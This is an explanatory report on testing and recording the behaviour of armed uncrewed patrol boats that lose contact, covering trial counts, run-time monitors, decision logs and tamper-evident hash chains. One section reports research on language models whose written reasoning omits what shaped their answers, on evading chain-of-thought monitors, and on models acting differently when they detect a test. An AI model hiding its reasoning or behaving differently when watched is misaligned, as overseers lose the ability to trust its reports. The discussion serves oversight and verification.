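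Loss of contact and bad navigation often occur together, so testing the fallback against each one separately is not enough. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where the two problems routinely coincide because there is no satellite navigation and the radio signal may fail. The drone's fallback is to retrace its path and land. The engineers had to consider that, even while following this fallback correctly, the drone might fly too close to a wall, hit equipment or, at worst, cause a fire or explosion.

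Tests need to cover the return of the link as carefully as its loss. Oktenli, who wants testers to plot a machine's permissions over time, notes in the Modern War Institute article that the Pentagon already requires most of the necessary tests, but not explicitly this one. On the patrol boat's plot for a night of intermittent jamming, the gun's line should drop to "locked" at the first long gap and stay there until an operator gives a fresh command. If the line rises sooner, the boat fails the test, even if the gun never fires. Oktenli also wants testers to check whether earlier evidence still holds after the software changes, which matters for boats that are updated often.

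The settings in the table combine in 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 ways. Testers rarely have time for all of them at sea, but 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, such as "under tow" with "downlink only". This method, called combinatorial testing, finds faults that two conditions cause together but can miss those that need three.

It can also miss timing faults, like the one that apparently affected the Fire Scout. Suppose a command causes trouble only if it arrives within a particular tenth of a second, and that in each trial a command arrives at a random moment in the ten seconds around the timeout. Each trial has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the fault, so testers running 29 trials would find it only about a quarter of the time. If they instead send the command a twentieth of a second later in each run, they will cover the whole ten seconds in 200 runs and are certain to find the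 fault.

Finally, testers should cut contact with many machines at once, as happened to the Navy's boats in the Starlink outage. Only a test with the whole group will show whether the boats drift into one another or converge on the same point, and whether there are enough crews to collect them.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for testing such systems near the end of their development. It covers operational testing, in which military testers examine whether a system works in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance for the earlier stage, when engineers can still change the design cheaply. A companion guidebook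 covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

The manual requires testers to combine real equipment with simulation so they can explore failure states and safely see how the system performs in degraded ones. Their plans must account for conditions that may push the system outside its expected limits, define the full range of conditions in which it will operate, and explain why the evidence covers that range. Testing the patrol boat only on a single calm afternoon should therefore be hard to justify.

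The testers must also keep back test data that the developers have never seen, including unfamiliar examples and erroneous inputs. Otherwise developers could, even without meaning to, tune the software to pass. The same idea would work for lost links if testers cut the link without telling the manufacturer beforehand when or where.

The evaluation also covers how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. A tester could cut the link to the patrol boat, wait an hour, ask its operators to mark on a chart where they think the boat is, and measure how far their marks are from its actual position. This would cost little and would test the directive and the crew's training as well as the software.

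Testing has to continue after the system enters service. The programme manager must set criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests. Testers must also support monitoring tools that can alert a crew, disengage the system, or return it to an earlier version or a "safer mode". This is useful for a boat whose software changes every few weeks, though the department leaves each programme to set its own criteria for retesting.

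The manual has important gaps in testing for lost contact. It does not explicitly require a lost-link test, so a programme could study degraded states at length without cutting the link under tow. It sets no minimum reliability or number of trials. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, until testing procedures for them mature. If a manufacturer trained the patrol boat's search behaviour by reinforcement learning, the manual would not cover the least predictable part of the system. A reviewer should ask early which parts of the software were trained this way and what other evidence there is that they are reliable.

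### How many trials are enough

The department gives no number, so the reviewer has to decide what failure rate is tolerable and then work out how many trials would show that the fallback meets it. If the fallback fails in a share p of lost links and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10 percent, 29 trials would all succeed by luck 4.7 percent of the time. Twenty-nine is therefore the smallest number of failure-free trials that lets the tester state with 95 percent confidence that the fallback is at least 90 percent reliable.

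| Failure rate to rule out, with 95 percent confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The figures in the middle column are roughly three divided by the failure rate. The last column is included because testers are often tempted to explain away a single failure. They should discount a failure because of rough seas only if they are sure the boat will never go out in them.

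Ninety percent reliability is poor for a safety function. If 24 boats lose contact together and each has a 10 percent chance of failing to follow its fallback, the chance that at least one fails is 92 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, it is 2.4 percent. Anduril, defending its approach to testing, cited the view that an 85 percent solution now is better than an unachievable perfect one that arrives too late. That is a fair argument for a reconnaissance drone that sometimes misses what it was sent to find, but a gun lock needs a much higher standard.

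The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Twenty-nine successes in daylight support a claim about reliability in daylight only. Showing 90 percent reliability separately in each of the 180 combinations above would take 5,220 trials. Nobody will run that many at sea, so testers have to argue that some differences don't matter, for example that the gun lock works the same way on the outward and homeward journeys. Such an argument can be good, but it rests on engineering knowledge, and the reviewer should be able to see the argument.

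The trials must also be independent and use the same software. If ten boats lose the same satellite on the same evening, that is closer to one trial than to ten. An update can introduce a fault that no earlier trial could have found, so in principle the count of trials restarts after each update. Anduril says that more than 200 of its engineers carry out thousands of tests a year at six sites. To judge how far those tests support relying on a fallback, a reviewer would need to know how many involved losing contact, and how many of those used the version now on offer.

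The trials would also take a long time. If each lasted a full ten-hour night, 3,000 of them would keep one patrol boat busy every night for more than eight years, or 30 boats for 100 nights. By then the manufacturer may well have updated the software. Testing parts of the fallback separately is more practical. A workshop rig that cuts the heartbeat, gives the gun ten seconds to lock and takes ten more to reset could run 3,000 trials in under 17 hours. The reviewer would learn a lot about the lock and its wiring, but nothing about how salt water affects them after a month at sea.

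The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because the risk to human life is different from that of crewed systems. This could allow more trials, and more realistic ones, for the same money. The recommendation makes sense for a drone alone on a desert range, but trials at sea can still endanger people, who launch, tow and collect the boats. The captain who went into the water in June 2025 was aboard a crewed vessel.

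### The failure rates in the mine treaty

International law sets numerical limits for one kind of weapon that must make itself harmless. The limits are in the technical annex to Amended Protocol II of 1996, the part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that covers mines and booby traps. They apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days with both mechanisms combined.

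Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain unexploded after a month, and up to 10 could still work after four months. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether for countries that have joined it. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or neutralisation and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and sets no percentages.

The protocol's two-stage design is worth copying. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the first can fail one time in 10 and the backup one time in 100, and both will fail together only one time in 1,000. A manufacturer can also test them separately, the first 29 times and the backup 299 times, for a total of 328 trials instead of 2,995, although the combined result then carries about 90 percent confidence rather than 95. This saving disappears if one cause can defeat both mechanisms, so testers need to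 look for shared batteries, clocks and software.

The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, for example a battery. This is a good backup because a battery runs down even if other parts fail. To back up the lock controlled by its main software, the patrol boat's gun could have a switch in the firing circuit that a spring opens unless valid heartbeats keep arriving. If the software crashes, the heartbeats stop reaching the switch and the gun cannot fire.

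Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the test manual contains a comparable figure for a lost-link fallback. A starting figure for the gun lock, such as one failure in a thousand, means little without the number of lost links. On the better satellite link described earlier, the boat would lock its gun about once a day. If the lock failed once in a thousand times, a single boat would have a failure about every three years, and a fleet of 24 would have one about every six weeks. Most of these failures would do no harm, because the link would return within seconds, but a commander should still know the fleet figure before accepting the failure rate.

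The mine standard requires states to have mines "designed and constructed" to meet these rates, but prescribes no test or level of confidence, so one manufacturer could rely on 3,000 trials and another on a calculation. Any future standard for lost-link fallbacks should specify the number of trials and the test conditions along with the rate.

### What simulation adds

Simulation is the obvious way to run thousands of trials. A computer can run a ten-hour night in minutes, repeat it exactly after a software change and test situations too dangerous to stage, such as a lost link while the gun is pointing near a fishing boat. It is also the only practical way to test a command at 200 moments around a timeout in all 180 combinations, which takes 36,000 runs.

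But 3,000 successful simulated runs support a failure rate below one in a thousand only under the simulation's assumptions. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't correct errors in the model. If the programmers assumed that the gun's motor always responds, even a million runs will never include a seized motor. Similarly, a simulation of the June accident would have been useful only if it had included the tow rope.

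Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris that engineers had to check against 20 requirements, in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limitations of the real hardware. That robot was on the ground with engineers beside it, and a simulation of a boat in a swell, with a wet antenna and a jammer nearby, can be wrong in many more ways.

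The Pentagon's manual requires testers to validate their simulations, focusing on how faithfully they represent the system and its environment. For the patrol boat, testers could simulate the 20 combinations and record the results before running the same 20 at sea. If the real boat takes 14 seconds to lock its gun where the simulation predicted 10, the engineers have to explain the difference before anyone relies on the simulation for the other 160. Agreement in 20 cases does not prove that the rest are right, but it gives a reviewer better evidence than the manufacturer's confidence.

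### Run-time assurance

Another approach is to reduce how much of the software needs to be trusted. In run-time assurance, a complex program, which may include learned components, steers the machine, while a much simpler program, the monitor, checks each proposed action against a few fixed limits. If an action would break a limit, the monitor hands control to an equally simple backup, such as "turn back towards the centre" or "stop". The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, which takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

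Engineers can verify a small monitor much more thoroughly than a large learned program, sometimes with a mathematical proof. Updating the complex program also invalidates less of the evidence, because the monitor stays the same. Farrell and colleagues report that run-time monitors on the debris-catching robot detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. In another of their cases, a monitor checked that an overhead robot in a simulated warehouse kept its distance from a human worker. These results are encouraging, but they come from controlled settings and show only that a monitor can catch the kinds of faults its designers had in mind.

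Suppose a monitor has to keep the patrol boat inside its rectangle. It must take control at a distance from the edge equal to the boat's speed times the reaction time, plus the room the boat needs to turn, plus the possible error in its position. At 8 knots the boat moves 4.1 metres a second, so with a two-second reaction time, 60 metres to turn and a position error of 20 metres, the monitor should take control 88 metres from the edge. The calculation doesn't depend on what the complex software is doing, so an engineer can check it on paper and test it in an afternoon.

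But the monitor relies entirely on its sensors to locate the boat relative to the edge of its area. If an enemy sends false navigation signals that shift the boat's apparent position by 3 kilometres, the complex software and the monitor will both be wrong by the same amount. The boat can then leave its area without the monitor detecting it, even though the monitor is working perfectly. A proof that the monitor's code is correct does not help, because it assumes the position is right.

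The verified rule can also be wrong. "Stay 80 metres from every object" is a simple limit that a monitor enforces well, but it helped to capsize a boat during a tow. A monitor is only as good as the backup it switches to. If it stops a dozen boats at once, the result may closely resemble the exercise of May 2025.

These problems affect some functions more than others. The gun lock is the best candidate for run-time assurance on the boat, because its monitor needs only the heartbeat, a clock and a way to verify the operator's order. A monitor that keeps the boat 500 metres from fishing boats needs radar that can pick out a small wooden hull in a swell, and it should not rely on the recognition software it is meant to check to detect those hulls.

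The monitor needs a second source for the boat's position, one that an enemy cannot falsify by radio. It could estimate the position from compass, speed and time. An unknown current of up to 1 knot can add up to 1 nautical mile of error each hour, so a boat that stays at least 2 nautical miles inside the edge could rely on this estimate for about two hours. After that, the monitor should end the patrol unless something other than the satellite receiver, such as a radar fix on a charted buoy, has confirmed the boat's position.

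## What the machine should record

Tests show how the patrol boat is likely to behave out of contact, but only a record made on board can show what it did on a particular night. Suppose the link returns at 06:00 and a trawler's skipper complains that the boat passed within 150 metres at 02:14 with its gun pointing at the crew. The boat had orders to stay at least 500 metres from other vessels. An investigator has to find out whether the skipper is right and, if so, why the boat came so close.

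Engineers should write down such questions before launch and check that they could answer each one from the log. If they start with the signals that are easiest to save, they may record engine temperatures in detail but nothing about the trawler. The table lists the investigator's questions, with an invented log entry from 02:14:06.

| Question | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone have intervened? | Link status, with uplink and downlink separate | Both lost for 6 h 14 min |
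| What was the boat allowed to do? | Permission state, and the event that last changed it | Patrol and watch. Gun locked at 20:00:10 by link timeout |
| Where was it? | Position, its uncertainty and the sensors behind it | Inside the area, to within 20 m, from satellite navigation and a radar fix |
| What could it sense? | Sensor inputs | Radar and bow camera working, port camera blank |
| What did the software take the trawler for? | Every candidate target or obstacle, with confidence scores | Object 31: buoy 0.62, small vessel 0.35 |
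| What else could it have done? | Options rejected, with reasons | Turn to starboard: rejected, longer route |
| What did it do? | Actions ordered and actions measured | Rudder ordered 0°, measured 0°. Speed 8 knots. Gun pointing forward |
| Which software was in charge? | Versions of the program, the learned model and the settings | Steering 4.2, recognition model 17, settings file 9 |
| Was anything broken? | Faults, restarts and warnings | Port camera failed at 01:52 |
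| When did it happen? | Time, its source, its likely error and a running entry number | Onboard quartz clock, error up to 0.45 s, entry 224,460 |

Together these entries show fairly clearly what happened. The software mistakenly classified the trawler as a buoy. The 500-metre rule did not apply to buoys, so the software held the boat's course. The gun stayed locked and pointed forward, but the boat was approaching bow first, so the skipper was probably right that the barrel pointed at the crew.

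Some of these fields are easy to get wrong. A confidence score of 0.62 is only the software's own measure, not a 62 percent chance that the object is a buoy. Recognition software often discards low-scoring answers, but here the correct answer had the lower score, so the log should keep both. Some steering programs compare several courses before choosing one, while others produce a rudder command without comparing any. For the latter, the field for rejected options should stay empty.

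The machine should record each change of permission at the moment it happens. If it only checked the gun lock every two seconds and a fault unlocked the gun for half a second, three times out of four the log would show the gun locked throughout.

### Why an ordinary flight recorder is not enough

Flight recorders exist mainly to explain crashes. A US Department of Defense (DoD) handbook bases its requirements primarily on recovering data after an aircraft crashes or disappears at sea, so that investigators can work out the cause. The memory is either in a deployable unit that leaves the aircraft before or on impact, or in a fireproofed unit that stays aboard. Recording maintenance and mission data is a secondary purpose. But the patrol boat came home undamaged, and the question is about something it did while everything except one camera was working.

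An ordinary recorder would show the boat's speed, heading and rudder angle as it passed the trawler. That would confirm the skipper's complaint but not explain why the boat acted as it did. On a crewed aircraft, the voice recorder often supplies the explanation, because pilots talk about what they see and what they intend to do. An uncrewed boat has no such conversation, so its software has to record what it detected and what it planned to do.

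The first edition of NATO's airworthiness standard for large drones requires a voice recorder in the control station. Its rules for an onboard flight recorder apply only "if required", and the certifying authority decides whether the station also needs a data recorder. The voice recorder may therefore be the only one that is always compulsory, and when contact is lost it records people who cannot see the aircraft.

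The station's data recorder would not help much. It stores what crosses the link, so it receives nothing from the aircraft after 20:00. It is also only required to hold the last three hours of flight, or the longest permitted flight if that is shorter. If a recorder of the minimum size kept running, by 23:00 it could have overwritten everything from before the link was lost. NATO's guidance lists "internal parameters associated with autonomous functions", which an investigator would want, among the data to save, but it puts them in this recorder on the ground.

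Other parts of the standard are worth keeping. Data from the aircraft must carry the time the aircraft generated them, and engineers must be able to align all the recorders to within half a second. The standard suggests GPS as the time reference for an onboard recorder. An enemy can fake that signal, so the patrol boat should also save the time from its own clock and record any sudden difference between the two. NATO also requires an assessment of whether a novel design needs extra parameters. A reviewer could use that clause to ask for the permission state and the list of candidate targets.

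### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of an open standard for recorders in robots that interact with people. The recorder saves what the robot sensed, the movements it ordered and those it made, and its decisions, ideally with reasons. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording should not change how the robot behaves. The record must also name a responsible person and give their contact details. For the patrol boat, that would be the watch commander who signed the directive.

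The draft does less to ensure that decisions are recorded than its aims suggest. The field for a decision and its reason is optional, and so are all the sensor fields, so a recorder could comply while saving little more than timestamps. The manufacturer or operator chooses what each decision code means. The record must include the recorder's version number but not the robot's. By default, the recorder saves movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera pictures every ten.

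In the draft's sample log, the commands "Halt" and "Run" have the same timestamp, although about ten seconds of other records lie between them. This is surely a typing error, but an investigator who found it in a real log could not use the timestamps to tell when the robot received permission to move again. Numbering the entries in sequence would at least preserve their order.

Winfield and colleagues wanted comments on a draft, and many of these choices are reasonable for a robot that talks to visitors. For a weapon, however, the decision field, the software versions and the permission state should be compulsory. The log should also show which target the operator selected, who gave the order and when, whether the sensors tracked that target without a break, where the gun pointed, and how much ammunition remained. The draft's checksum can reveal accidental damage, but detecting deliberate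 changes requires something stronger, such as a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one.

The ethical black box overwrites its oldest records first when its memory is full. After a long loss of contact, the oldest records show how the link failed and whether the gun locked. A weapon's recorder should protect those records and overwrite routine ones instead.

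### What drone researchers recommend

American universities, funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, have studied recorders for civilian drones in more detail. ASSURE's *A55 Identify Flight Recorder Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration* (2024) starts from the rules for crewed aircraft and adds items specific to drones. Its list for all drones includes the status of the data link, a warning when transmission fails, the start of any failsafe and the state of any payload release mechanism. An investigator could use these records to establish when the link failed, when the failsafe began and whether the drone dropped anything.

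For drones at autonomy levels 3 to 5, on a scale from 0 (remote control) to 5 (machines working together), the team recommends recording everything that goes into and comes out of a learned model, and the model's exact configuration whenever it changes. The team sees no need for extra records at levels 0 to 2, because a pilot should always be able to step in before a crash.

A lost link undermines that reasoning. A drone that a pilot normally flies by remote control belongs near the bottom of the scale, but once the uplink fails nobody can step in, and its software may have to avoid obstacles and choose a landing place alone. The requirements for the recorder should therefore depend on the most the software may do by itself, including after it loses contact, and not on how people usually operate the machine.

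The team acknowledges that it could not settle some questions. The table of recording rates lists only "TBD" (to be determined) for cameras and laser scanners. No common file format exists, so each manufacturer's log may need different tools, and some small drones encode their flight data, which makes recovery harder. ASSURE's earlier *A20 Final Report* (2021) proposed a data standard built around accident categories, including loss of command and control. If operators pooled records in such a form, they could count how often fallbacks start.

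The researchers also tested whether the record would survive. Most small drones save their data on a micro-SD card, the kind used in phones, in a socket that doesn't protect it from a crash or fire. All the cards tested in an oven stayed readable, including some that spent ten minutes at 200°C, though their makers rate them only to 85°C. When pressed with a rounded point, some cards of one make failed at a load of 35 pounds, about 16 kilograms. The failed cards showed no visible damage, so a card that looks intact may still be unreadable.

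The team then simulated 41 crashes of three small drones into aircraft, walls, vehicles, people, water and the ground. In 33 of them, the acceleration at the recorder exceeded 1,500 times that of gravity, the limit in the shock standard for such cards. The highest was 17,500 times gravity, averaged over half a millisecond. ASSURE did not subject real cards to such shocks, so the results suggest that cards might fail in a crash but don't show how many would survive. It also left immersion in water to later work. Makers rate the cards for 72 hours under one metre of water, which would offer little protection if the patrol boat sank.

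### Replaying learned software

In the invented entry, recognition model 17 labelled a trawler as a buoy. Such a model's behaviour comes from training on examples, and it may contain millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Saving them all at 02:14 would explain very little, because usually no single number stands for "buoy".

Saving the inputs and the model version is more useful than saving the internal numbers, because an engineer can then rerun the decision and learn more about its cause. The engineer loads model 17 on a workshop computer, feeds in the saved radar and camera data, and checks whether it again gives "buoy 0.62". If it does, the engineer can change one thing at a time, perhaps removing the spray from the picture or adding a view like the one the port camera would have supplied, and see whether the model then recognises the trawler.

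Gaps in the logged data are probably the most common reason a replay fails to match the original. The model may have processed full-quality pictures while the log kept compressed video, which loses fine detail, or it may have processed ten pictures a second while the log kept one. Tracking software also stores earlier observations, so a replay that starts at 02:14 with an empty memory may differ from the original immediately. To prevent this, the log needs regular snapshots of that memory. If the software uses random numbers, the log also needs the starting value used to generate them.

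The log should also record when the sensor produced each input, when the input reached the software, and in what order the inputs arrived, because a busy processor may have skipped a picture, or the radar data may have arrived just after the camera data instead of just before.

Two computers can produce slightly different results from identical inputs, because rounding depends on the order of the sums. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a computer that adds 1 to 100 million and then subtracts 100 million gets 0. If it subtracts 100 million from 100 million first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Chips that do many sums in parallel may not do them in the same order each time. Usually this changes only the last digits of a score, but if the software treats anything above 0.5 as a vessel, scores of 0.50001 and 0.49999 lead to different courses. Once the replay departs from the boat's actual course,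 it is of limited use, because the saved pictures were all taken along that course.

Software that keeps learning during a mission is the hardest to record. The version that made a decision at 02:14 will have changed by 06:00, and nobody can reconstruct it unless the log saved each change. That is a good reason to forbid weapons from learning while out of contact.

The log must also keep the model's original outputs. Without them, an engineer who gets "buoy" from the replay cannot tell whether the model gave the same output on the boat. Before approving the system, a reviewer can ask for a rehearsal in which engineers record a night at sea, replay it and count how many decisions match. The manufacturer should keep every fielded version of the software, with a computer that can run it. If the software changes every few weeks, a complaint made a year after an incident may concern a version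 twenty updates old.

ASSURE warns that a model's decision may be impossible to retrace even from complete inputs. A replay that matches the record shows that the same model makes the same mistake when given the same data. Finding out why the model learned to make that mistake may also require the training data, which the manufacturer holds ashore.

### When the machine writes down its reasons

Some systems include a language model, which can write out its reasoning before it chooses an action. By 2026 a common recommendation for AI agents was to save this text, including the plans they rejected. However, the text is another output of the model, and it may leave out what determined the action. An investigator who reads "Object 31 is a buoy, so there is no need to turn" may still not know why the machine did not turn.

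Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so an honest account of its reasoning should have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

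Those models are old by now, and quiz questions are easy enough that a model may not need to write out its steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that models had much more trouble hiding their aims when a task was too hard to do without written steps. The text is therefore likely to be more informative about a complicated plan than about a quick decision to hold course. As of 2026, some models can also detect that they are in a test and may behave differently there, so even if the text closely matches a machine's actions on a test range, it may not do so on a real patrol.

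Written reasoning is still worth saving, with the time the model produced it. Text from before the action may be part of how the model reached its choice, whereas an explanation it writes for an operator at 06:00 is a reconstruction. An engineer can test the stated reason by replay. If the model wrote that it held course because of a buoy, the engineer can relabel the object as a trawler and rerun the decision to see whether the boat still holds course, which would mean the buoy was not the reason.

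### How much storage ten hours needs

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds. Two hundred parameters of four bytes each, saved ten times a second, come to 200 × 4 × 10 × 36,000 = 288 million bytes, or about 0.29 gigabytes. Video at 4 megabits a second is half a megabyte a second, or 18 gigabytes for each camera over ten hours. The other figures in the table assume a list of 50 objects and a recognition model that reads colour pictures of 640 by 640 pixels, ten times a second.

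| What to keep | Data per second | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 parameters | 8 kB | 0.29 GB |
| 50 candidate objects, 40 bytes each, ten times a second | 20 kB | 0.72 GB |
| Compressed video, one camera | 0.5 MB | 18 GB |
| Exact pictures that the model reads, one camera | 12.3 MB | 442 GB |

The parameters and the object list are so small that there is no good reason to leave them out. Even the exact pictures would fit on one of the largest micro-SD cards, which hold 2 terabytes. If a manufacturer says that the boat has no room for a decision log, probably nobody planned for one. Sending the data ashore is harder than storing them, because a satellite link may take hours to carry even the compressed video.

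Small recorders can still run out of space. UST Media, a trade publisher, describes one for small drones with a 64-gigabyte memory, enough for 4,000 hours of telemetry before it overwrites the oldest data. The same memory would hold less than nine hours of video from four cameras on the patrol boat. By 06:00 the recorder would have overwritten everything before about 21:07, including the video recorded when the link failed.

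Saving camera footage only around events reduces the storage needed. The recorder holds the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and, when an event occurs, saves them along with the next 90 seconds. In a 600-minute night with 40 events, it keeps 80 minutes. That cuts the compressed video from 18 to 2.4 gigabytes per camera, and the exact pictures from 442 to 59. The parameters should still be recorded continuously.

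If the recorder saves pictures only when the software detects a vessel close by, it saves none of the trawler, because the software mistook it for a buoy. The mistake that caused the incident also keeps the evidence from being recorded. These triggers also miss failures to act, such as passing a person in the water whom the software did not detect, and changes too gradual to count as an event.

If the recorder also saves one minute, chosen at random, from every ten, it is certain to catch part of any encounter that lasts twenty minutes, but it will probably miss a one-minute pass. These samples add 1.8 gigabytes per camera. To catch short passes, the recorder needs triggers that do not depend on recognition, such as any movement of the gun, any change of permission, or any radar echo within 500 metres. The radar trigger would have saved the pictures of the trawler, though buoys would also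 set it off often, using 60 megabytes per camera each time.

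## Protecting the record from tampering, capture and destruction

The patrol boat's log can settle the trawler skipper's complaint only if the entry the software wrote at 02:14 is still intact in the morning. Someone in the navy might, for example, change the distance to the trawler from 150 metres to 550, so that the boat appears to have followed its orders. An enemy might capture the boat, read the log and add false entries. The log might also be lost if the boat sinks. A defence against one threat can make another worse, since extra copies help a record survive a sinking but give an enemy more chances to capture it.

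### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and the same file always gives the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it. In a toy version, the recorder adds the previous fingerprint to the distance it has measured, multiplies by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

| Time | Distance to object 31 | Calculation | Fingerprint |
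|---|---|---|---|
| 02:13:06 | 289 m | (0 + 289) × 37 = 10,693 | 693 |
| 02:14:06 | 150 m | (693 + 150) × 37 = 31,191 | 191 |
| 02:15:06 | 291 m | (191 + 291) × 37 = 17,834 | 834 |

If somebody changes 150 to 550, the second fingerprint should be 991, so the stored 191 reveals the change. Replacing 191 with 991 doesn't hide it, because the third fingerprint should then be 434 instead of 834. Deleting the middle entry or swapping it with the last one is also detectable, since 291 metres directly after 693 gives 408 instead of 834.

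The toy function is easy to cheat, because a distance of 1,150 metres also gives 191. With a good hash function, finding such a match is practically impossible. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of SHA-256, a common function that condenses the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. A small change to the text would give a very different result.

Even with a good hash function, a chain does not reveal every change. If somebody removes the last entry, the other two still match. Because the calculation uses no secret, somebody who changes 150 to 550 can recalculate everything after it and leave a consistent chain of 693, 991 and 434.

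The chain also preserves false data just as it does true data. If the recognition software labels a trawler as a buoy, or an enemy's navigation signal shifts the boat's apparent position by 3 kilometres, the error stays in the log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which John Kelsey, who helped design one of the best-known schemes for protecting logs, warns that such logs work only if the machine writes true entries to begin with.

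### Keys that change with every entry

A secret key stops outsiders from recalculating the chain. The recorder combines each fingerprint with the key to make a seal that nobody can forge without the key. But the key has to be aboard, so an enemy who captures the boat may find it.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a recorder that seals each entry with a secret key and then replaces the key, so that someone who captures the machine cannot use its current key to forge earlier entries. To make the next key, the recorder puts the current one through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. It then destroys the old key. The shore station holds a copy of the starting key, which a courier can deliver before launch, so it can recalculate every later key and check every seal.

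If an enemy boards the boat at 03:00, the log, at ten entries a second, already has 252,000 entries, and the boarders find only the key for the next one. They cannot forge the entry from 02:14, because its key no longer exists aboard. They cannot read it, because the recorder encrypted it with a second key derived from that destroyed key. But they can write anything they like from 03:00 onwards or delete the whole file. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptography cannot prevent either.

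The recorder must destroy every copy of the old keys. Flash memory often keeps copies of data that software has overwritten, so the recorder should hold the keys in working memory that loses its contents without power. A power cut then ends the chain, so the boat needs a spare starting key, with a copy ashore, to begin another.

Changing the keys does not protect the end of the log. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik point out that an intruder wants to delete the latest entries, and that the shore cannot tell they are missing unless it knows how many to expect. Logging at a fixed rate would give it that number, but Ma and Tsudik consider this a poor use of an ordinary computer. The patrol boat already logs at a fixed rate, so it should have 360,000 entries by 06:00, and a log that stops at 270,000 needs an explanation. For machines that log only events, Ma and Tsudik combine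 the seals into a single running seal and erase the separate ones. An intruder who removes the last entries then cannot produce a seal that fits the rest.

If the boat is lost, an unfinished log is no longer a sign of tampering. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) shows that an intruder can delete the last entries and then crash the machine, so that the log looks as it would after a power failure. The paper proposes scattering encrypted entries across the memory in an order that only the verifier can reconstruct. The intruder can then delete entries only at random, which the verifier can distinguish from a real crash because a crash loses the last ones.

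A mathematically sound sealing scheme can still be implemented badly. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, by Dörre and Ottenhues, describes such a flaw in the logging program on most modern Linux computers. The program can seal its logs with a new key at fixed intervals, but its checking tool did not verify that an old entry's seal came from the right interval. An intruder could therefore invent an entry for any past moment and seal it with a current key. The developers have fixed the flaw, which had existed since they introduced sealing in 2012. A reviewer should pay someone to forge a log and see whether the checking tool detects the forgery.

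### Fingerprints outside the navy

These methods protect the log from an enemy but not from the navy, because anyone with the starting key can recalculate all the later keys, rewrite the night's entries and reseal them without leaving a trace. The trawler's skipper therefore has little reason to trust the log. An outside party can prevent undetected rewriting by holding the latest fingerprint, since a change to any earlier entry would produce a different one.

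Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built such a system for software agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. It sends out a 32-byte fingerprint at intervals and keeps the log private. They consider write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit and a time-stamping service suitable for parties that have agreed on one in advance. For parties that haven't, they recommend a public blockchain. Their prototype added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. For the patrol boat's 360,000 entries, that would be about 17 seconds of processing and 184 megabytes of storage, an overhead small enough to be little reason for leaving the system out.

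However, the boat cannot send fingerprints while the link is down. If it sends one every minute, the last goes out at about 19:59 and the next at 06:00. The navy cannot reach the boat in between either, so if the boat sends its latest fingerprint to the outside party in its first message at 06:00, nobody ashore will have had a chance to alter the night's entries. Fingerprints would still not expose false entries written by software that was rigged before launch.

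Before launch, the navy can also file fingerprints of the starting key, the signed orders and the installed software. Mittelsteadt proposes that arms inspectors hold a fingerprint of a weapon's software, so they can detect later changes without keeping a copy of the code. On the patrol boat, a software fingerprint would help show whether recognition model 17 was the one aboard.

### Sealed records of each attack

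*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) discusses a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. It proposes that inspectors check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack, because the same machine can be either kind, depending on its software, and governments would be unlikely to let inspectors read that software. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that governments could load a different version soon after an inspection.

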